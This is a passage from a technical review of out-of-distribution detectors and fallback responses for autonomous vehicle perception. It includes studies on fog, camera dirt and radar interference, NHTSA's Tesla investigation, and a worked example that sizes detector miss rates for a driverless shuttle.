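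The argument fails under a shift such as fog, which lowers the probability of the correct class. Scores from foggy images therefore tend to be near the top of the ranking, and more than 10% of them exceed the threshold. Adding foggy images to the calibration data doesn't fully solve this because the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 1% of frames are foggy, a system could include the correct class for 91% of clear frames and no foggy ones, and still meet the 90% target.

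In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) add a second threshold, above which the system withholds its prediction. They set it where the share of unreliable predictions withheld most exceeds the share of reliable ones withheld. They tested the method on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on ModelNet40, a set of point clouds of single objects.

With a target of 90%, the prediction sets for CIFAR-100 contained the correct class for 92.3% of images with mild motion blur but only 77.2% with heavy blur, an error rate of 22.8% when 10% was permitted. On ImageNet, the sets still contained the correct class for at least 90% of images with fog. Across the perturbations, the average ImageNet set also grew from 9 classes to 21, which is too many for a planner to make much use of.

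The system withheld 27% of predictions for CIFAR-100 under mild blur and 58% under heavy blur. On ImageNet, it withheld about half even under mild perturbations. According to the paper's abstract, the share rose from 13.5% to 63.4% with severity, but the first figure is from the point clouds and the second is from ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues do not state which class's probability the second threshold applies to in operation. It cannot be the correct class's, because the system has no access to the correct label.

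Withholding a prediction suits unfamiliar objects and mild perturbations that make classes hard to tell apart. It becomes dangerous if the planner treats a missing prediction as a missing object, so the system should withhold only the class and still report the object's position. Like safety margins, withholding doesn't help when the network has missed an object.

### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

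Slowing down is an appropriate response to any perturbation that shortens the range of perception. Vassilev and colleagues' formula for the stopping distance also gives the highest safe speed. On a wet road, with a reaction time of one second, a car that recognises pedestrians at 40 metres can drive at up to 42 km/h. If fog cuts that distance to 20 metres, the limit is 28 km/h. To set the limit, the system needs a good estimate of the recognition distance, which a detector that only reports "abnormal" does not provide. Slowing down on a motorway also increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

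A car can also fall back on a simpler perception system. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with two monitors. The first compares the object lists of several neural networks within a zone that grows with the car's speed, and excludes any network that disagrees with the majority. The second checks the camera image for unfamiliar scenes. When it raises an alarm, the car switches to a program that groups lidar points and classifies them by fixed rules about size and shape. If this is not enough, the car stops, and a remote operator can take over.

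The researchers tested the monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. In the first test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network assigned no vehicle class, and the car made an emergency stop. Two networks cannot form a majority, so the system could not determine which one to exclude. In the second test, a person lay on the road in a position missing from the training data, and the car stopped again. After the researchers retrained the network on the recorded scene, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

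These demonstrations did not include miss rates or false alarm rates, and Aslam and colleagues had not yet tested the switch to the simpler program. That program should help with unfamiliar objects because it doesn't depend on training data. It is less promising in fog, which degrades lidar too. The Volkswagen Passat that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested also grouped lidar points by geometry, and it collided at every severity of simulated fog.

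A stopped car is not necessarily safe, because traffic behind it may not stop in time. Fog that makes a car stop also makes it harder for other drivers to see. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it is unknown whether an alarm made the cars stop. A train may be safer leaving a tunnel than stopping inside it, and an aircraft has to abandon its approach and fly on. Engineers therefore need to define a safe state for each place the system operates in. On a motorway, it might be stopped on the hard shoulder, which the car can reach only if its remaining sensors work.

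Handing over to a driver keeps the vehicle moving but takes time. A car at 110 km/h travels 153 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to take control. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an alarm triggered by the sight of an obstacle would come too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the alarm.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns the timing of such warnings. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million cars, and described the suspected defect as a failure of the system's controls "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent to Tesla less than three weeks later, mentions both detecting and responding to such conditions, which it says arise from relatively common traffic occurrences.

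In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. The problem description (NHTSA, 2026) now concerns the failure of the camera-monitoring software "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Investigators want to know whether drivers get "sufficient time to respond", according to the agency's report as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. A detector that recognised glare correctly, but only a second before impact, would not give drivers enough time.

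The number of crashes in the case has grown from four to nine. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* adds that the agency is examining six more incidents for a possible connection. It also reports that Tesla introduced the monitoring software when it stopped using radar. Without radar, the driver is the main fallback when fog or glare degrades the cameras.

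In 2024, Tesla changed its visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to overlook it when the warning is correct. The change is part of an NHTSA inquiry, for which the agency requested information from Tesla in July 2026. The inquiry is an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

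### Telling a degraded sensor from a new environment

The right long-term response depends on what has changed. A degraded camera needs replacing, whereas a new environment calls for new training data. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by monitoring a network's inputs and outputs separately. In its example, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line while taxiing. A degraded camera makes the images grainy, but the aircraft still strays from the line about as much as before. At a new airport, both the images and the deviations from the line change.

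Each monitor trains a small network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time. The monitor keeps a running score M, which after n guesses, S of them correct, is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

M starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. If the guesses are random, M's expected next value equals its current value, which makes M a martingale. By Doob's inequality, an alarm set at M = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely over the whole period, however long it lasts. Starting from M = 1, thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

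In simulated taxiing with a degraded camera, the input monitor raised the alarm after an average of 15 samples and the output monitor after 26. At a new airport, the output monitor raised it first, after 16 samples compared with 23 for the input monitor. Because both monitors respond to both kinds of shift, the diagnosis depends on which one responds first. It was correct in every trial. The network's squared error was 0.17 before the shift, and Hindy and colleagues then measured it after different remedies.

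| Remedy | Degraded camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retraining on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Retraining with more weight on recent data | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replacing the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |

Replacing the camera hardly helps at a new airport. Retraining the network to cope with a bad camera does help, but it leaves more than twice as much error as replacing the camera.

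The method is too slow to prevent an accident. Hindy and colleagues intend it for gradual changes over many trips, and say that a sudden danger requires an immediate fallback. The method could also mistake fog for a degraded camera, because fog changes the images but not necessarily the vehicle's path. Engineers can add monitors for causes they anticipate. When the team added one for brightness, it was the first to respond in 89% of brightness shifts and never responded to the other two kinds of shift. A monitor for contrast might identify fog in the same way.

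### Training on perturbed data before deployment

Developers can reduce the need for all these responses by training the network on perturbed data, which lowers the probability p in the miss-rate budget. This training suits perturbations that developers can anticipate and that leave enough of the signal for the network to use.

Lambertenghi and colleagues tried this with the camera network that steers their Passat. They made one altered copy of each training image by applying a random perturbation at a random severity, then trained the network further on the originals and the copies. They then drove the car with the original and the retrained network in real conditions on a 450-metre street, three times each.

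| Condition | Original network: runs completed | Share of the route covered in failed runs | Retrained network: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42–62% | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43–60% | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 13–67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35–61% | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one. The retrained network also drove slightly better in normal conditions, with an average deviation from the reference path of 1.02, compared with 1.18 for the original. The simulated perturbations were simple and often looked little like real mud or glare, so variety in the training images may matter more than realism, at least for this network.

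The result is impressive for such a simple measure, but the team trained and tested both networks on the same street. Although the training recordings came from autumn and the tests from winter, with different parked cars, a network trained on the route may need less information from a dirty image. The retrained network also had twice as many training images, and the team did not compare it with a network trained for equally long on clean ones. Even if the runs were independent, 12 successes would only rule out failure rates above about 22% with 95% confidence.

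Training on perturbed data can also change what a detector should do. A monitor that reads the network's activations needs new tests, as it does after any retraining. An image-only detector will still raise an alarm for the same mud, even though the car can now drive with it. Unless engineers raise the severity at which that alarm starts, the car will keep slowing down or stopping in conditions it can handle.

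## Working through a complete selection

### Published guidance

The review by Hodge and colleagues covers OOD detection for safety most broadly. It sorts detectors by the stage of development at which they help: preparing the data, training and verifying the network, or operation. It also distinguishes filters, which are part of the perception network, from wrappers, which are separate models around it. A filter saves computation, but its performance depends closely on the network's. The review does not sort detectors by perturbation or safety integrity level (SIL), though it refers to SIL when discussing ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time, and suitable only for verification and low-SIL systems.

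As a rule of thumb, Ferreira and colleagues say that a monitor that examines only the input works well if engineers can define the operational design domain (ODD) clearly and the network makes practically no errors inside it. Otherwise, they prefer a monitor tailored to the network. But they find no agreement on which technique or network layer suits which case.

Standards do not settle the choice either. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), a paper on monitoring image classifiers, reports no known standard that prescribes a method for detecting inputs outside the model's scope. According to Aslam and colleagues, the car industry also has no standard procedure for arguing that AI-based perception is safe. The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques for reducing risk, but *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) reports that for ASIL D,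 about two thirds of them do not apply to machine learning or would need adapting.

Industrial publications give useful but partial advice. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* (Henne, Gansloser and colleagues), a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, surveys families of detectors and calls for datasets that represent the intended area of use. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis project with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) chose a distance between network features because it grew as object detection got worse, but they tested it only in a simulator.

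Nobody appears to have published a procedure that goes from the kind of perturbation, to the performance loss it causes, to a detector that satisfies a given integrity level. The steps below combine the methods covered so far, and no one has tried them as a whole on a real vehicle.

1. List the perturbations the vehicle will meet and estimate how often each occurs.
2. Measure how much each one harms perception, and how often that harm becomes dangerous.
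3. Divide the tolerable hazard rate among the perturbations and calculate how many dangerous failures the detector may miss.
4. Shortlist detectors that respond to the perturbation and run fast enough on the vehicle's computer.
5. Set the threshold from the number of unnecessary stops the operator can accept, then measure the miss rate.
6. If no detector passes, change the operating conditions, the sensors or the perception network, and repeat the calculation.

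### A driverless shuttle

The example here is a driverless shuttle with four cameras, a lidar and a radar. It travels at 30 km/h on a fixed route through a town. All figures for the shuttle and its detectors are invented unless a source is named.

With a reaction time of one second, the calculated stopping distance is 13 metres on a dry road and 23 on a wet one, so failing to detect a person 60 metres away is not yet dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues recommend using the hazard analysis in this way, to find the situations in which an error matters. The engineers therefore measure the share of people within 25 metres that the combined sensors detect, which is 98% in normal conditions.

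Their target is at most 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour from overlooked people, the upper limit of SIL 2, though a real driverless shuttle might well need a stricter target. Each of the three perturbations gets 2×10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶, and the remaining 4×10⁻⁷ covers errors on familiar inputs and all other causes. The response to an alarm fails one time in 500. With these values, the hazard-rate formula gives the permitted miss rates in the table.

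| | Dirt on one camera | Dense fog | Radar interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | Once in 50 hours | Once in 100 hours | Once in 5 hours |
| Measured loss: people found | 95% instead of 98% | 70% instead of 98% | 97.8% instead of 98% |
| Episodes with a dangerous failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Permitted failures of detector and response together | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
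| Permitted miss rate of the detector | 1 in 125 | None achievable | About 1 in 10 |
| Shortlisted detectors | Comparison over time; density model on pretrained features; matching of camera and lidar objects | Density model on pretrained features; lidar point and intensity statistics; visibility meter | Noise-floor statistics; matching with camera and lidar objects |
| Chosen detector | Comparison over time | Density model and visibility meter, after other changes | Noise-floor statistics |
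| Mitigation | Wash the lens; if the alarm persists, treat the blocked area as unseen and stop at the next safe place | Slow to 10 km/h and wait at the next safe place | Rely on camera and lidar until the noise falls |

Interference is ten times as frequent as lens dirt, but its detector can be allowed to miss a far larger share of episodes because the camera and lidar still find nearly everyone. The interference column is also the least certain. Testers would need about 300,000 episodes without a dangerous failure to confirm that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, so in practice they would have to estimate it from how often the camera and lidar overlook the same person. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the detector could miss only about 1 in 100 episodes.

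The engineers also have to check whether perturbations coincide. If each burst of interference lasts ten seconds, the radar is affected for an average of two seconds per hour, so a burst rarely coincides with a person stepping out in fog. Mud on the radar cover could last for hours and coincide with fog much more often, so mud and fog together would need their own column.

For lens dirt, comparison over time looks for a patch that stays put while the scene moves. It takes little computation and gives the location of the blocked area, which the planner needs. It cannot work while the shuttle stands still, so the shuttle should drive away from each stop at walking pace until the check has finished. In tests by Keser and colleagues, the density model recognised almost all simulated drops on the lens, but it gives one score for the whole image and would have to run on four cameras. Matching camera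 and lidar objects takes too long on a quiet street, because the check needs several objects before a pattern of misses stands out. To support a miss rate of 1 in 125, the chosen detector must catch every one of 375 staged failures.

The noise-floor check requires the radar's raw signal, so the engineers must buy a radar that provides it. Since no study has tested such a check on recorded interference, they also have to collect their own data. They could make realistic recordings with two of the fleet's shuttles waiting at the same stop, because the shuttles carry identical radars, and radars with similar chirps disturb each other most.

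### Setting the threshold from unnecessary stops

A higher threshold causes fewer unnecessary stops but more misses. The permitted miss rate therefore sets the upper limit on the threshold, and the operator's tolerance for unnecessary stops sets the lower limit. Unnecessary stops delay passengers and can make those who are standing fall. Hodge and colleagues add that too many false alarms make operators distrust the detector.

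Suppose the operator accepts one unnecessary stop in 50 hours. Interference alarms never stop the shuttle, so the dirt and fog detectors can each cause one stop in 100 hours. The engineers record 2,000 hours of normal driving on the route. They run the complete alarm logic on the recordings, including any rule that an alarm must last half a second, and count the resulting stops rather than individual frames.

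They use the first 1,000 hours to choose the lowest threshold that causes at most four stops. The budget allows ten, but a detector that averages ten will sometimes cause fewer by luck. It has a 3% chance of causing four or fewer and a 7% chance of causing five or fewer, so four is the highest count that gives 95% confidence. The engineers check the threshold on the second 1,000 hours, because a threshold chosen to suit one recording usually does worse on another. They then measure the miss rate at this threshold. If it is too high, no threshold satisfies both limits, and they need a different detector or one of the changes in step 6.

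The operator can make better use of the same score by adding a second, lower threshold. The shuttle slows to 15 km/h when the score passes the lower threshold and stops only when the score passes the higher one. Slowing down causes little disruption, so the operator can accept it much more often than stopping.

Henriksson sets thresholds from a requirement on accuracy, using a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. The detector rejects pixels whose features are too far from the training data. For each threshold ε, Henriksson calculates

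risk(ε) = 1 − overlap between predicted and true areas among the accepted pixels

coverage(ε) = share of pixels accepted

Suppose a system must achieve an overlap of at least 95% and a coverage of at least 50%. Without a detector, the network does not meet the overlap requirement. Lowering the threshold until the risk falls to 0.05 reduces coverage to 62%, so the system then meets both requirements. If the required overlap were 98%, no threshold would be strict enough. The remaining options, according to Henriksson, would be to revise the requirement, train the network further or narrow the ODD.

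The curve used in this example comes from the network's training images, so coverage on new images would probably be lower. Coverage also weights all pixels equally. The 38% of pixels that the detector rejects could be mostly sky or could include every pedestrian, so a requirement for the shuttle should be based on the number of people instead of pixels.

### Testing on perturbations kept out of tuning

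Hodge and colleagues warn that models may do well on the kinds of OOD data they already know and poorly on new ones. Henne and colleagues state the basic precaution, which is never to adjust a model's settings on test data. For a detector, this rule has to cover whole perturbations as well as individual images. The engineers can therefore divide their data into three parts:

- tuning data, with simulated fog and mud
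- a test of known perturbations, with real fog and mud from other days and other streets
- a test of unknown perturbations, such as low sun, wet snow and condensation inside the lens, which nobody uses until the settings are final

Frames from one episode are correlated, so they must all stay in the same part. Ferreira and colleagues want the tests to include every threat that the safety analysis identifies, so the third part cannot replace the second.

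The engineers can also treat fog as an unknown perturbation by leaving it out of the tuning, then do the same with mud. Suppose the density model misses 1 in 20 fog episodes when tuned on fog, and 1 in 4 when it isn't. The first figure belongs in the fog budget, but the second is a better guess for perturbations that nobody has listed. If unlisted perturbations cause 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and the detector misses a quarter of them, they use up 2.5×10⁻⁷ per hour, more than half of the 4×10⁻⁷ that the engineers set aside for all other causes.

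A test set loses its value once the engineers use its results to change the detector. They should keep one set for a single use at the end, and collect a new one if the detector fails.

### Combining detectors

If either of two detectors can trigger the response, the system misses a failure only when both detectors miss it, but it also makes the unnecessary stops that each one triggers. The operator's limit on stops then has to cover both detectors, so each threshold must be higher and each detector misses more failures on its own.

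Suppose each detector misses a share m of failures. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss m² of them. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the share is

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

If each detector misses 5% of failures (m = 0.05) and their misses are independent, both miss 1 failure in 400. If their misses are correlated with ρ = 0.6, both miss 3.1% of failures, or about 1 in 32, so the second detector adds little.

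Two detectors that use the same features are likely to have correlated misses. For example, the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance can both be computed from the same feature vector z of the perception network. If the network maps a foggy image to almost the same z as a clear one, no calculation on z can tell the two images apart, and both detectors miss the fog. The detectors can still complement each other when z does change, since one may flag a deviation that the other misses. But the inputs that both miss because z barely changes set a lower limit on the combined miss rate, and adding a third detector on z does not lower it.

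Detectors with different inputs can be nearly independent. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the image statistics and the box abstraction together caught 35% of the errors on unperturbed images. Two independent detectors with the same individual detection rates would have caught 36%. This result may not hold for a particular perturbation. Under medium frosted-glass blur, each detector missed most of the errors, and the two may have missed mostly the same ones. Testers should count the errors that both detectors miss under each perturbation instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

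### When no detector meets the fog budget

The failure budget for the detector and the shuttle's response combined is 1 in 1,000 dangerous fog episodes. The response alone fails in 1 in 500, so the system would exceed the budget even with a perfect detector. The density model misses 1 in 20 episodes. This is roughly in line with Keser and colleagues' tests, in which the better models accepted 4–8% of real foggy images, although a rate per image does not translate directly into a rate per episode.

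The engineers have three options:

- Narrow the operating conditions. The operator cancels the service whenever the forecast includes fog, which avoids nine in ten fog episodes.
- Make perception more robust. Training the network on foggy data reduces dangerous failures from 1 in 50 fog episodes to 1 in 200.
- Add a diverse sensor. A visibility meter sends a beam of light through the air and measures how much the fog scatters, without using the cameras or any network. It misses 1 in 50 episodes.

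If the meter and the density model failed independently, they would both miss the same episode about 1 time in 1,000. But a bank of fog 20 metres ahead may not have reached the meter, and it may look like a pale wall in the image. Suppose this causes both to fail in 1 of 200 episodes. Adding the independent misses brings the combined miss rate to about 0.6%, or 1 in 167.

| Other changes | Dangerous failures per hour | Permitted miss rate | Density model alone (1 in 20) | With visibility meter (1 in 167) |
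|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2×10⁻⁴ | None achievable | Fails | Fails |
| Training on fog | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 in 500 | Fails | Fails |
| No service when fog is forecast | 2×10⁻⁵ | 1 in 125 | Fails | Passes |
| Both | 5×10⁻⁶ | 1 in 26 | Fails | Passes |

The meter and the restricted service are enough in theory, but the engineers would probably fail to prove it. The detectors and the response together fail in 0.8% of dangerous episodes, below the permitted 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the engineers would need the shuttle to get through 300 dangerous episodes without a failure, and it has only a 9% chance of doing so. Adding fog training raises the permitted failure rate to 4%, which shortens the test to 75 episodes and raises the chance of passing to 55%. The extra training helps mainly by making the system easier to verify.

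The restriction also leaves the fog that forecasts miss, which may be patchier and more sudden than average, and therefore harder for both detectors. On a fixed route, the operator could put visibility meters beside the road where fog usually forms, to warn the shuttle before it gets there.

After the fog training, the engineers must retest any detector that uses the perception network's features, because further training can improve or degrade it. Henriksson and colleagues tested three detectors on four image classifiers at every tenth pass through the training data. The detectors improved as the classifiers became more accurate, but deteriorated quickly once a classifier began to memorise its training images. In the worst case, they could no longer separate normal images from random noise.

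### Sharing a processor with the perception network

The calculations so far assume that every detector finishes in time. On a small vehicle, the detector may share a processor with the perception network, so a slow detector delays the network. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) studies this problem with a simulated car.

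The car has one camera, and a network detects vehicles and pedestrians in each image. If the network detects any, the car brakes. An OOD detector examines the same image, and the car also brakes if the detector raises an alarm. Both have to finish before the next image arrives, 250 milliseconds later. If either runs late, the system discards the unfinished work and proceeds as if that component had found nothing.

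For each image, the network can produce a true or false detection, correctly or wrongly find nothing, or miss its deadline. The detector has the same five possible outcomes. Yuhas and Easwaran use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that can cause it, to reduce these to two dangerous events:

- E₀, no braking for a hazard: the detector raises no alarm or is late, and the network either overlooks an object or is late while one is present.
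- E₁, braking without a hazard: no object is present, but the detector raises an alarm or the network reports an object.

They weight E₀ three times as heavily, because it can lead to a head-on collision, while E₁ can cause another car to hit the vehicle from behind:

risk = 3 · P(E₀) + 1 · P(E₁)

An invented example shows how a more accurate detector can increase the risk. Suppose an object is present, and the network misses it in 10% of the images it processes in time. A fast detector raises an alarm in 80% of cases and makes the network late in 2%. The network then fails in 11.8% of cases and the detector in 20%. If these failures are independent, both occur in 2.4% of cases, and the car does not brake. A slower detector raises an alarm in 95% of the cases it finishes in time, but it is late in 30% of cases and makes the network late in 20%. The network then fails in 28% of cases and the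 detector in 33.5%, so under the same assumption the car does not brake in 9.4% of cases, about four times as many as with the fast detector.

Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 100 short drives in the CARLA simulator and added rain at ten levels, from 0% to 90%. They counted images with more than 10% rain as OOD because the network's performance began to drop at about that level. They measured run times on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer whose graphics processor had to finish one program before it started the other. The detector always ran first because the network would otherwise have occupied the processor for nearly the whole interval.

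Both candidate detectors were based on autoencoders. One rebuilds the whole image and measures the error. The other uses only the first half of the autoencoder, which compresses the image, and checks the part of the compressed representation that responds most to rain. A search program varied the type of detector and the image sizes for the detector and the perception network, then trained each combination and calculated its risk. Trying different thresholds took little extra computation because the program could reuse the stored scores. It considered only combinations that used no more processor time on average than the best network without a detector.

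| | Network alone, 4 images per second | With detector, 4 images per second | With detector, 3 images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 |
| Image size for the network | 192×192 | 160×160 | 384×384 |
| Confidence threshold of the network | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Image size for the detector | – | 64×64 | 16×16 |
| Processor time used | 93% | 92% | 66% |

At four images per second, the detector reduced the risk by two thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210. The 42.3% reduction reported in the abstract is the difference between these values in percentage points. The detector that rebuilds the image had a higher risk than the other detector in all the experiments, because it often missed its deadline. The best settings for the network also changed once it had to share the processor, so an engineer who optimises the network before adding a detector may miss the best combination.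 At five images per second, no combination was feasible. At three, the extra time did not lower the risk further, because the accuracy of the two components had become the limiting factor.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset count as OOD, a far larger share than a real car would encounter. Most of the remaining risk comes from unnecessary braking, yet Yuhas and Easwaran do not compare their system with one that brakes at every image. That system would never miss a hazard, and its risk would equal the share of images without an object, which could be low on busy simulated streets. The published formulas also favour the combined system, because they count every missed deadline as a missed hazard for the network alone, even on an empty road, but only those with an object present when the detector is added.

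The model also assumes that the two components' results are independent whenever both finish in time, because developers trained them separately. Under this assumption, an alarm is no more likely when the network overlooks an object than when it works correctly. A good detector should raise alarms more often when the network fails, but one that fails in the same rain as the network would raise them less often. Yuhas and Easwaran point out that results from consecutive images are not independent either, and that the risk estimate is valid only if the test data match what the car will encounter.

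Late alarms matter for the shuttle too, because at 30 km/h and four images per second it travels 2.1 metres between images. The density model chosen for fog relies on a large vision model, which would run much more slowly on a small computer than on the data-centre processor Keser and colleagues used in their tests. The engineers could run it on one camera once per second, since the shuttle covers only about eight metres per second, or give it a separate processor. Published run times help little with this decision, because Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report them and even fewer consider the worst case. The engineers therefore have to measure delays on the shuttle's own computer with all programs running, and count every alarm that comes too late for the shuttle to stop as a miss.
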